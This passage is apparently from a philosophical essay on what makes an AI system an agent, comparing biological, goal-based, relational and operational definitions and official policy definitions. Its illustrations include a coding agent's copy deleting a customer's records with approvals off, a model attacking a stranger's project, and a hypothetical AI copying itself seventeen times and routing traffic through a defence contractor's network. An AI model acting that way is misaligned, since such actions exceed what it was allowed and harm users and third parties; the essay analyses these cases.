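They need this second level because a hunger striker plainly acts while working against the survival of every cell in their body. But once a self-sustaining pattern of habits is enough, software is harder to exclude. Suppose a coding agent keeps a file of working rules, follows them, and rewrites them after each job, so that a rule lasts only as long as the agent keeps using it. The agent's own activity would then sustain the pattern. The pattern may be too thin to count, but the lack of a metabolism would no longer be the reason to exclude it.

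*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) presents a model intended to meet all three conditions. The model relies on feedback control, which a thermostat also has, to meet the normativity condition. The paper concedes that the hard part, how a system settles on "meaningful" goals internally, is not yet clear. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, reserve the word "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves. They find that only organisms currently do so, but they don't claim that this will always be true.

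The definition requires something close to self-maintenance, though not life, and one can fairly ask why acting should require self-maintenance. A robot that nothing could damage and that never ran out of power could still compare several garden layouts, pick one and plant it. It would seem very odd to deny that the robot had planted the garden. Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that nothing would matter to such a robot, so it could not really prefer one garden to another. That may be right, but it is a theory of where preferences come from, and it would not persuade somebody who accepts that the robot has preferences.

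### Goals and self-control that come from inside

Other researchers also require goals to come from within the system, but without appealing to biology. *Critique of Agent Model* (Xing, Deng and Hou, 2026) examines AI systems on five points: goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. It calls a system "agentic" if its competence lies in workflows that engineers have built around it, and "agentive" if these five things arise inside the system. It attributes genuine agency only to agentive systems. Deng wrote when introducing the paper online that better agents come from "models that can harness themselves".

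They propose a design for such a model, which would break large goals into smaller ones, keep an identity that changes over time, try out plans in a separately trained model of the world, and regulate its own thinking. In a passage Downes quotes, they also want learning to be "continuous and endogenous", with the system updating its parameters from both what happens when people use it and situations it has imagined.

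The refund workflow is agentic on this account, and a coding agent mostly is too, because its harness supplies the loop, memory and permissions. The distinction may be sound engineering advice, but it is less clear that it marks where agency begins.

Suppose a coding agent's prompt tells it to run the tests before reporting that a job is finished. The developer then trains the model until it does this unprompted, and deletes the instruction. Part of the system's self-regulation has moved from the prompt into the model, so the system is now more agentive. But the rule is not much more the model's own, because it came from the same people for the same reason and the model had no more influence over it than before.

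Developers already do something like this on a larger scale. In Constitutional AI, a method Barandiaran and Almendros describe, people write a list of principles. The model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers, and the developers train it on the revisions. They then use a second model, trained on the same principles, to score its answers. The model takes part in every stage, but people wrote the principles and chose to run the procedure.

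A goal can still be one's own if it has an outside cause, however, or people would have no goals of their own either. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (2022) draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that children's self-control develops from what other people say to them. An adult encourages a child, points to what matters and suggests a plan. Later the child says such things aloud while working alone, and this private speech gradually replaces the adult's guidance, which looks a lot like moving a prompt's instructions into a model's weights.

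The two cases probably differ, if at all, in what happens after the norm is adopted. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that social norms start outside the individual and become the individual's own when he or she takes them in, acts on them, and is affected by succeeding or failing. One could add that a person can revise them. A child whose parents made her practise the piano may later give it up, or find reasons to play that her parents never had. The requirement of continuous learning in *Critique of Agent Model* seems to me more promising than the requirement of location, because a system that learned from its work could come to hold its goals for reasons it found in that work. A system whose weights stay fixed can revise a goal only within a session.

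*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that AI systems are already distinct actors because their goals are not identical to those of their makers or users. According to the paper, a model's objectives come from a mixture of training, instructions and accumulated memories that no human fully controls, and the model forms subgoals as it works. Many people assume instead that all of an AI system's goals are derived, meaning that the system has them only because a designer or user gave it them.

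The first half of this seems right, because nobody gave Mythos 5 the goal of attacking a stranger's project. But a goal that nobody else has is not necessarily the system's own. A thermostat whose dial jams at 35 degrees will hold the room at a temperature that no designer or user wanted, but it has not acquired a goal of its own. Arbel and colleagues therefore need a further reason to attribute the goals to the model, such as the fact that it pursues its unintended goals with some intelligence.

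### One deletion, five possible actors

All of this assumes that we know which thing we are asking about. Suppose the shop gives a coding agent a bug in its refund system to fix:

1. One running copy of the model finds old test records in the database. It writes a note that they should go, with a warning that some real customers' records look very similar.
2. It starts a second copy to do the clearing out.
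3. The harness shortens the note to save space and drops the warning.
4. The second copy deletes a customer's records. The shop's programmer had turned off the setting that asks for approval.

| Candidate | What happened, on this view | What is awkward about it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | One thing wrote the warning and then ignored it | It was also working for thousands of other customers at the time |
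| One running copy | The second copy deleted the records without having seen the warning | It stopped existing when the job ended |
| The character the model presents | The same careful assistant did both, if the copies share a character | A different prompt could have given the same weights another character |
| Model plus harness | One system forgot its own warning | Updating the harness may replace the culprit |
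| The firm | The shop deleted its customer's records, using software | Nobody at the shop decided to |

The deletion looks like recklessness on one row, an innocent mistake on another, and forgetfulness on a third, though the facts about the database are the same in all three.

Philosophers who have written about this mostly favour the running copy or something close to it. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users are talking to a virtual entity bound to one thread of conversation and its memory. He calls it a "quasi-agent" and identifies it with neither the abstract model nor the hardware. The hardware is a poor candidate because a single conversation can jump between chips in different places. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) favour the copy because, as a model writes, its attention mechanism draws on its earlier processing of the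 same conversation, which links one moment to the next a little as memory does in a person. Treating the copy as the individual also weakens one of the complaints in *Transforming Agency*. Running the model leaves the weights unchanged, but it changes the conversation, so the copy's own activity would shape it.

Beckmann and Butlin think the character cannot easily be dismissed either, whether there is a separate character in each conversation or a single one across them all. According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), Anthropic has proposed its models' "Assistant" persona, rather than the underlying network, as the object of moral consideration. That proposal concerns which entity we might wrong, and the entity we might blame could be a different one.

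The best evidence for counting the harness as part of the agent comes from engineering. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the same model can be reliable or unstable depending on how the surrounding software words its prompts, stores its memories and decides when to retry. In the shop's case the harness lost the warning, so an investigator who examined only the model would miss the fault. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) identifies the agent with the organised loop of behaviour that the components make possible, rather than with any of the components. But a loop of behaviour is an activity, and it is unclear how an activity could itself delete anything.

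*The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary around an individual AI. *The Pando Problem* compares AI systems to Pando, a stand of aspens with shared roots and identical genes. Someone counting trunks and someone counting root systems will reach different totals, and both can be right. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* describes work by Douglas and colleagues, who found that how a model's identity is framed can change both its behaviour and its reports about itself, so asking the system won't settle where the boundary lies.

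The blogger Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, calls the search for the thing we are talking to interesting but ultimately a dead end. He may be right about conversation, but Arbel and colleagues show why the question matters more once AI systems can do damage. They imagine a user who lets an AI improve the home internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models, and months later the FBI calls because one of them had routed traffic through a defence contractor's network. To hold a human liable, the law must tie each act to a person, which they call thin identity. To deter the AI itself, the law needs thick identity, a lasting unit with coherent goals, because penalising the wrong unit deters nobody. They do not think a model, a copy or a thread is reliably such a unit.

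Their solution is to create the individual by law. An "A-corp" would be a company that people own and AI systems run. It would hold money and computing power, and it could act only with a secure digital certificate. Its AI managers would have reason to share control only with systems that shared their goals, and A-corps that chose badly would run out of resources and "die". Nobody has tested this prediction, since it depends on how such companies would compete. An A-corp's first boundary would be set by law, but after that, like the bacterium and unlike any language model, it would have to keep itself going or cease to exist.

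### Agency as a property of the arrangement

Agency may not belong to a single actor. On what CSIS calls the relational view, it emerges from an arrangement of technology, people and institutions. CSIS contrasts this with internalist views, on which agency lies inside a bounded system, and embodied views, on which it depends on how a system copes with its physical surroundings. Its main example is a military planning tool. The tool's recommendations depend on which databases engineers let it search, how its screen presents the options, how much officers have been trained to trust it, and who is allowed to approve what. CSIS concludes that when something goes wrong, responsibility is spread across designers, commanders and institutions.

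This is a good guide to investigating the shop's case. Whoever wrote the harness chose to shorten notes, the programmer turned off approvals, and the shop kept test records beside real ones. Changing any of these would probably have saved the data, but investigators looking for the component at fault might have overlooked all three.

It is much less convincing as an account of who acted. A surgeon depends on nurses, instruments, a training system and hospital rules, and an inquiry into a botched operation should look at all of them, but the surgeon still made the cut. The fact that many things contributed to an act doesn't show that they acted jointly, or that no single one of them did it. Spreading responsibility too widely may also leave nobody responsible, which would suit a company that wants to blame its software.

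Gardner and Baulin go further and propose that we stop dividing the world into agents. They suspect that we look for bounded agents because people naturally see the world as made up of bounded objects, and they propose that AI researchers study the dynamics of whole systems instead. This may well be good advice for designing AI, but someone whose records have been deleted will still want to know who deleted them.

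### Is agency relative to a frame of reference?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, have an explanation for why the five answers differ. They argue that nothing is an agent absolutely, only relative to choices that an observer makes. They start from the conditions in *Defining Agency*, but count adapting to circumstances separately from having a goal, and take the resulting four in turn:

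1. *Boundary.* The physicist Niels Bohr described a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. One can likewise draw a learning program's boundary around its whole neural network or only around the last few layers, and quantities such as its best possible policy may change with the choice.
2. *Source of action.* A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not the source of its fall. But methods for finding the source, such as that of Kenton and colleagues, depend on which variables the investigator includes, and can find an agent with one set of variables and none with another.
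3. *Goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can pass for one that wants 20 degrees. Since some goal can be made to fit any behaviour, an observer needs a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, to pick out the meaningful ones.
4. *Adaptation.* If any change in output counts, a thermostat adapts whenever the room cools. If only a change in its rule counts, it never does.
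5. A system is an agent if, given a boundary, it meets the other three conditions. Whether it is an agent therefore depends on all these choices, which together make up a "reference frame".

Abel and colleagues describe the choices as arbitrary, but most of their evidence supports only the weaker claim that agency is relative. Velocity is relative without being arbitrary. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and about 105 km/h relative to the ground. Once someone specifies the frame, the passenger's speed is a fact they can get wrong. The purpose often determines which frame to use. For example, a ticket inspector trying to catch the passenger needs the speed relative to the train.

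The explanation for the deletion also depends on where the boundary is drawn. The deletion followed from a faithful reading of instructions if the boundary is around the second copy, but from a lost warning if it is around the model and harness. An engineer who wants to prevent another deletion should draw the wider boundary, because it includes the fault. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle, which would not be an arbitrary one.

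The comparison with velocity is weak in one respect, because nobody has exact rules for how agency changes from one reference frame to another. Physicists have such rules for velocity, and they know which quantities are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues say they have not yet defined a reference frame mathematically or formally proved their claim.

One way to make the choice of boundary less free is to let the world suggest it. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, looks for patterns in which every part makes every other part more probable. His intuition is that one rarely comes across half a living organism. For a pattern in two parts, the measure is:

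integration = log₂ [ *p*(whole) / ( *p*(part 1) × *p*(part 2) ) ]

Suppose each half of a cell appears in a given spot with probability 0.01, and the halves only ever appear together. The integration is log₂ (0.01 / 0.0001), or about 6.6 bits. For a cell and an unrelated pebble beside it, the probability of the whole is the product of their separate probabilities, so the integration is zero. When a pattern has more parts, Biehl tries every way of dividing it and keeps the lowest score, so one unrelated pebble disqualifies a collection.

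Biehl notes that soap bubbles pass this test, so it can at most identify individuals, some of which may be agents. The measure behind it takes far too long to calculate exactly for large systems, so it cannot yet be applied to a coding agent. Someone must also specify which variables the world contains and how probable their states are. The measure shows that, once these are settled, the boundary between a cell and a pebble need not depend on the observer. Bohr's stick makes it hard to say exactly where a person ends, but that does not make the person's location arbitrary.

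## Definitions that can be tested on an AI system

Nobody can yet calculate Biehl's measure for a coding agent, but buyers, regulators and researchers have to classify AI systems now. They need an operational definition, which specifies what to observe or measure to decide whether something is an agent.

Two assessors working separately should reach the same verdict on a system when they apply a testable definition, even if the seller renames the product. The definition should also sort the eight test cases usefully, since one that admits all eight would be easy to apply but pointless.

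High agreement between assessors can be misleading when both call most products agents, because they would often agree by chance. Suppose two assessors each pick 90 out of 100 products at random and call them agents. They will agree on about 82 products, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If two real assessors who each accept 90 products agree on 85, that is only about three more than expected by chance.

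### Minimum requirements

Bent proposes three requirements that a system must meet before anyone calls it an agent:

- environmental impact: its actions change its surroundings in a lasting way that others can observe or measure;
- goal-directed behaviour: it pursues objectives by planning and acting in several steps, and its goals adapt to circumstances;
- state awareness: it keeps an up-to-date representation of its surroundings, which persists from one interaction to the next.

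The objectives may come from outside the system, so a coding agent can qualify even though a user typed its instructions. A system that qualifies is then graded as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal complexity, temporal coherence, learning and autonomy.

The first requirement is the easiest to test, since anyone can check whether a customer's refund arrived. The second is much vaguer. Bent says an agent's goals should not be "fixed optimization targets", yet counts an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner with a single cleaning objective as an agent. Language models with tools may qualify if their behaviour goes "beyond simple pattern matching", but two assessors could read the same log and disagree about whether it does. Bent also excludes static expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, partly because they do not learn, even though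 learning is one of the graded dimensions and not a minimum requirement.

An ordinary thermostat fails because it does not plan or keep a record. A smart thermostat might come closer, since Bent's example of threshold-level temporal coherence is a home system that maintains temperature settings and remembers recent preferences. Only the requirement to plan several steps would then clearly exclude it. Bent acknowledges that researchers still need to develop measurable standards.

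### Working out what to do at run time

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes agents, which generate a policy, from systems that execute one. His example of a system that executes a policy is an operator in Kubernetes, software for running programs across many computers. The operator compares the actual state of the system with the desired state and corrects any difference. It may work unattended for months, but a developer has specified the corrections in advance. An agent receives a goal in ordinary language and works out a new course of action.

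Foster writes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal", and defines an agent by four components, (*G*, Π, *M*, *E*). *G* is a goal, which may be incomplete or change over time. Π is the policy generator, which determines what to do at run time. *M* is memory that persists across interactions, and *E* is the set of available actions and observations. The definition excludes the Kubernetes operator, a robot on a fixed path, and a language model that keeps no memory between requests.

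Planning programs have also generated courses of action for decades. Foster mentions Remote Agent, which planned for a spacecraft a quarter of a century ago. He replies that engineers gave such planners a complete model of the possible states and what each action would do, whereas a language-model agent has to discover some of what its tools do as it works. A chess engine would not qualify as an agent by that standard, because its programmers gave it the complete rules. The distinction is useful to engineers, who can inspect a fixed policy before release but not one the system will form later. It is less convincing as an account of where acting begins, because a person playing chess also knows what every move does.

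Foster concedes that systems fall on a continuum from fixed procedures through planners to open-ended agents, and that a trained model is a fixed function while it runs. He does not say exactly where on the continuum an assessor should draw the line.

### Criteria for a catalogue

Researchers who compile a catalogue of agents do have to draw one. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, listed 67 systems as of the end of 2024. They looked for a combination of four properties, taken from earlier work by Chan and colleagues:

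- underspecification: the system can achieve a goal without precise instructions on how to do it;
- directness of impact: it affects the world with little or no human mediation;
- goal-directedness: it behaves as if it were pursuing an objective;
- long-term planning: it makes plans and carries them out step by step.

The catalogue left out systems without a "meaningfully higher degree of agency" than ChatGPT-4o. Its compilers also used some discretion to include systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released. Assessors using this method would have to agree on how much agency ChatGPT-4o had before they could compare other systems with it.

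Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, adopted stricter criteria. They started with 95 candidates and kept 30. Every system had to meet all four of these conditions:

| Property | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Perform most tasks independently, relying on the user for critical decisions |
| Goal complexity | Accept a high-level task without step-by-step instructions, and reliably make at least three tool calls by itself |
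| Environmental interaction | Have write access to a computer and be able to choose tools |
| Generality | Handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks |

Parts of this test are easy to apply, such as counting tool calls in a log and checking permissions for write access. But three calls are weak evidence of a complex goal, since looking up the weather in three cities could take that many. The generality condition suits a catalogue of influential products, but it does not seem necessary for agency, since a system that could only repair software would not become more of an agent by learning to book flights.

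The researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each of the 30 systems, and a second person reviewed every entry. They found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 entries, or 2.7%. This low rate does not show that separate assessors would agree about which systems are agents, because the entries covered such things as prices, release dates and safety policies, and reviewing an existing answer makes agreement easier.

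Neither Staufer and colleagues' test nor Bent's was meant to identify AI actors. Staufer and colleagues say they use words such as "agentic" as shorthand, without attributing human-like intentions or agency to the systems. Bent similarly coined "agenticness" to avoid the philosophical associations of "agency".

### Profiles instead of a verdict

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score systems from 0 to 5 on each of their four dimensions. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and on whether that environment is simulated, physical, or one that the system can affect only through people. They illustrate the method with four systems, some of them now old:

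| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A profile records differences that a yes-or-no answer would leave out. The car works with less supervision than Claude and has more effect on its physical surroundings, but it can do fewer kinds of tasks. A regulator could use this information to decide how closely to monitor each system.

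Applying the scales to a thermostat exposes some problems. A minor effect on a physical environment scores 3 for efficacy, so the thermostat gets the same score as Claude and a higher one than AlphaGo. Its autonomy is harder to score because it fits both level 1, a system that can do a single automated task, and level 5, a system that performs all its tasks without oversight. Two careful assessors could therefore score it at opposite ends of the scale.

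The published scores are also debatable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a 3 for goal complexity, the level at which a system can break a complex goal into subgoals, but they also write that it lacks the reasoning to do this for sufficiently complex requests. They agree that consistent measurement needs further work.

Profiles still have some thresholds. At the bottom of the goal scale, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel state that "an entity that does not pursue a goal is not an agent", and they say the same of anything that cannot influence its environment.

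The threshold for agency can shift in practice. The checklist in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) follows Bommarito and colleagues in requiring a goal, perception and action for "Minimal Agency". But the "action" option may be unavailable for some types of system, such as an assistant that only retrieves information, and the software then awards minimal agency for a goal and perception alone. The label therefore doesn't mean the same thing for every system, though this has limited consequences because the label does not affect the framework's final risk rating.

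### Functional agency

Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. Their "functional agency" has three conditions:

1. The system uses information from its environment to generate actions directed towards an objective.
2. It can represent how actions are related to outcomes.
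3. When that relationship changes, it can adapt so as to maintain or improve its performance towards the objective.

The first and third conditions refer to an objective, but the system need not have chosen it. Miehling and colleagues are interested in whether the system can find its own way to reach that objective.

On their account, a thermostat generates actions in the simplest possible way, by reacting to the current temperature. It has no model of outcomes, because its designers built in the relevant assumptions and the physics of heating takes place in the room. Its rule is fixed, so it also cannot adapt. This is a better reason for excluding it than its lack of a language model. But a thermostat with an extra part to reverse its rule would meet the third condition and pass Kenton and colleagues' test. It would arguably also meet the second condition, since its current rule would record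 which way the heater worked.

Foster excludes a model without memory, whereas Miehling and colleagues also attribute a degree of functional agency to a language model by itself. They say that the model adapts to its context and has an outcome model of the weakest kind, made up of correlations between prompts and responses. But someone can know that people carry umbrellas on wet days without knowing what opening one would do. It is hard to see how a language model that had only correlations could represent the effects of actions, as the second condition requires.

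### What may the system start without asking?

CSIS recommends that defence agencies stop asking whether a system is an agent because it has certain characteristics. It proposes six questions instead:

- Where does the system sit in the organisation's decision-making?
- What can it initiate by itself, and what requires human approval?
- Does it work in a team with people or with other AI agents?
- Who is responsible when it acts?
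- How do earlier design choices and work processes shape its outputs?
- Which human routines does it disrupt, and how?

Suppliers would answer such questions on "agent capability sheets", and testers would use the answers to choose their tests. They would put highly autonomous systems with access to critical equipment through demanding scenarios, deliberate attacks and exercises with staff. Systems that only give advice might need less testing.

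The question about approval is the most useful for an operational definition because the answer is often in the system's settings. The shop might let its refund system pay up to £50 by itself and require a manager to approve anything larger. Two assessors who read those settings should agree on the answer without needing to know whether the system has a goal.

But authority, like autonomy, depends on how an organisation uses a system. Foster leaves authority out of his definition for a similar reason. An agent may be able to delete a database without having permission to do so.

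Permission to start something is also different from taking the initiative. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* treats the ability to judge whether and when to act as a further development beyond the minimum for agency, so a coding agent that works only when given a task can still qualify. The minimum has five elements: perception, intent, an assessment of what matters, constraint and feedback. This definition also involves a goal, since agency begins when "action is organized around an aim".

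### Official definitions in 2026

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) examined eleven legal and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. The European Commission says that agents are "not a separate category of AI under the AI Act", the European Union's main law on AI. It considers the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models sufficient to cover them. So if the shop's refund workflow is an AI system, the Act can apply to it whether or not anyone calls it an agent.

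*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) identifies four properties that distinguish agents from other AI systems: using tools autonomously, planning several steps, interacting with an environment, and adapting during a task. It argues that these properties worsen some of the risks that the EU AI Act already covers.

The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* compares the features that existing definitions mention most often. The OECD's summary of that work, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes AI agents as "systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy", adapting to changing inputs and using tools as needed "to achieve specific goals". A test based on this definition would be very permissive, because "a degree of autonomy" sets no minimum. The summary generally reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated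 agents that pursue complex objectives over longer periods. It carries a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily the OECD's official views.

In February 2026, the US standards body NIST launched a programme for "AI agents capable of autonomous actions" (*Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). The phrase does not mention goals, but readers must still decide what counts as autonomous.

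Osmond and Jego think it is a mistake to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. In their view, the important change is structural, from a model that runs once to one that runs in a loop with tools. A small, old model with permission to alter a database can therefore be highly agentic, while the most advanced model has no agency if it only writes text. An assessor could check for such a loop by reading the code. But their definition also requires "minimal human intervention once objectives are set", which is a matter of degree, and the pursuit of "defined goals".

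### A test that leaves out goals

Goals are difficult to identify, and even a thermostat may have one, so it is useful to see how well a definition can work without them. The following test, offered for examination, combines conditions from these sources but does not appear in this form in any of them.

1. The system's outputs take effect without a human step.
2. The system selects its steps at run time.
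3. Changed results change its later steps.
4. The assessor has specified the unit being judged.

In practice, the assessor should start with the fourth condition and list the model version, harness, tools and permissions that make up the unit before testing it. This stops two assessors from disagreeing merely because they are judging different things. For example, the adviser that controls a greenhouse through another program may fail the test by itself but pass when assessed together with that program. The list doesn't settle which part is the real actor.

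To test the first condition, the assessor uses the logs to trace several outputs to the changes they produce, and checks whether a person has to approve or carry out any step in between.

To test the second condition, the assessor asks the developer for a rule stating which step follows each possible result, or the odds of each step if the system behaves randomly. A person must be able to apply the rule by hand in under a minute. The assessor then gives the system twenty different results and compares its steps with the rule. If the rule is right every time, the steps were fixed in advance. The refund workflow's developer could write such a rule in a few lines, but a coding agent's developer could offer only the model's weights, which nobody can apply by hand.

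To test the third condition, the assessor pauses the system halfway through a task, copies it, and gives the copies different results. The assessor needs to repeat this because language models vary between runs. Suppose 20 copies of a coding agent are told that a test has failed, and 20 are told that it has passed. If 18 of the first group edit the code again but only 2 of the second group do, the result clearly affected what they did next. This test is easier to pass than Kenton and colleagues' because the system doesn't have to adapt to its actions having new effects.

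### Scoring the eight cases

In the table, "loosely" means that the system's next step depends on the current situation, but only through a short rule fixed in advance. Such systems meet the second condition only on a loose reading.

| Case and unit | Takes effect without a person? | Selects steps at run time? | Changed results change later steps? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat connected to a heater | Yes | Loosely | Yes | Passes on the loose reading |
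| Marble and bowl | No, the marble only moves | No | Only if a flick counts as a result | Fails |
| Homing torpedo after launch | Yes | Loosely | Yes | Passes on the loose reading |
| Bacterium | Yes | Loosely | Yes | Passes on the loose reading |
| Chess engine connected to an online board | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the opponent replies | Passes |
| Chatbot answering one question | No, a person must use the answer | No, it takes one step | No, it stops | Fails |
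| Fixed workflow with access to payments | Yes | Loosely | Yes, within the programmer's branches | Passes on the loose reading |
| Coding agent with approvals turned off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |

The strict reading distinguishes the coding agent from the fixed workflow. Engineers who define an agent as a model using tools in a loop also want to make this distinction. The strict reading does not require a language model, so it can count the chess engine as an agent. But it excludes the bacterium, which Barandiaran and colleagues regard as a clear case of agency.

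If the coding agent's user turns approvals back on, the system fails the first condition, although it still chooses its steps in the same way. A builder whose client must approve every decision is still building. But if we dropped the condition, the greenhouse adviser would probably pass by itself, even though it only answers questions. The condition seems to be a better test of how much supervision a system has than of whether it can act.

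### Thermostats and arbitrary limits

On the loose reading, the refund workflow also passes the test, so the shop can't use the test to distinguish it from a system that works out its own steps. People who already call thermostats agents won't object to this reading. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) uses a thermostat to illustrate the classic idea of an agent, saying that it perceives the temperature, "decides" whether that matches the set point, and acts.

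The strict reading excludes both only because of the one-minute limit. An engineer with an hour might be able to work through a simple route-planning program by hand, so a longer limit could change how that program is classified. Requiring three tool calls rather than two or four is equally hard to justify.

Arbitrary limits are sometimes acceptable. A voting law needs an age, even though people don't suddenly become mature on their eighteenth birthday. A regulator can defend a limit on tool calls in the same way, provided that the limit catches most of the systems that need attention. This defence doesn't help us decide whether a coding agent deleted a customer's records as its own act, because the answer should not depend on whether someone could apply a rule in 59 seconds or 61.

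### Designing around the test

Once a limit is public, makers can design products to fall on whichever side of it suits them. A company could combine three tools into one, so that the same work takes one call instead of three. It could add an approval button that staff press without reading, or sell the program that gives advice separately from the program that carries it out. Osmond and Jego describe a similar problem with levels of autonomy. If regulators treat only the top two of five levels as agentic, they create a safe harbour for systems at the third level that already use tools in a loop.

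Assessors can respond to all of these tricks by counting changes to the outside world instead of tool calls, checking how often reviewers refuse an action, and judging products in the combination that customers install. But each response requires more judgement than counting calls, so assessors are more likely to disagree.

### Steps towards what?

The test also probably relies on goals after all, because a step is usually a step towards something. A box could measure the temperature to several decimal places, scramble the number with a calculation too long to do by hand, and use the result to choose which of ten switches to flip. Its outputs would take effect without a person, nobody could state a quick rule for its next step, and a different measurement would usually lead to a different switch. The box would therefore pass even the strict reading of the test, as the coding agent does, though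 its behaviour isn't directed at anything.

We could exclude the box by requiring the system's changes to be useful. If a command fails, for instance, a coding agent tries another way of doing the job, whereas the box just flips another switch. Miehling and colleagues include a requirement of this kind in their third condition. But a change can be useful only in relation to some outcome, so the definition again depends on a goal.

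Calling the box an agent would wrongly suggest that it might work around obstacles. A safety inspector ought to worry about the box, but can do so just as well by classing it as unpredictable machinery.

A better repair is to bring back goals in a thin sense. Before the test, the assessor names an outcome and then checks that the system pursues it with some plasticity and persistence. The marble can pass this part of the test but has no steps to select, and the box would have no reliable way of reaching any particular outcome. The assessor does not need a full or correct description of the system's goal, only one outcome that it reliably works towards. The choice of outcome still matters, because a coding agent might qualify if the assessor named "passing tests" but not if the assessor named "working software".

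### One definition or several?

An engineer may be content with a test that counts a chess engine as an agent but not a bacterium, while a biologist may find the same test useless. Perhaps they should use different definitions. Some people who work on AI safety argue that agency is not a natural kind. A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is divided rather than what interests us, such as gold, whose atoms all have 79 protons. People, firms and coding agents do not obviously share a comparable property.

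The argument draws on Derek Parfit's view of personal identity. He thought that, once we know how a person's body, memories and character are connected over time, there is no further fact about whether they are still the same person. Similarly, once we know what a system represents, how it chooses and what it can affect, there may be no further fact about whether it is an agent. Treating agency as a single thing could also mislead researchers into assuming that real agents pursue goals ideally, and that existing systems are imperfect versions of them.

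If this is right, it would be better to have different definitions for different purposes than a single one. A buyer could ask about permissions, a tester about run-time selection, and a philosopher about reasons. Both versions of the AI Agent Index already take a similar practical approach. Casper and colleagues and Staufer and colleagues choose criteria suited to studying systems that affect society, without deciding between existing definitions.

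Critics object that the argument sets too high a standard for natural kinds. On a more relaxed view, associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, a concept only needs to be useful in science. Biologists use the concept of a species even though the boundaries between species are blurred, and agency might qualify in the same way. Critics also point out that evolution and reinforcement learning both tend to produce things that sense their surroundings and act to bring about outcomes, so the resemblance between these products may not be an accident of how we classify things. Showing that nothing maximises utility perfectly also does not rule out looser ideas of a goal-driven system.

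Bent's more practical objection to leaving the term open is that researchers end up with competing benchmarks for "agents" that measure different things. But Bent's main remedy is for researchers to say which dimensions they are studying and to what degree, and someone who prefers several definitions could accept that.

Having several definitions makes it easier to choose a convenient one. A company could tell customers that its refund system is an agent because it selects its own steps, then tell a tribunal that it is not an agent because it has no intentions. Both statements could be true, but they would mislead people unless the company said which definition it was using.
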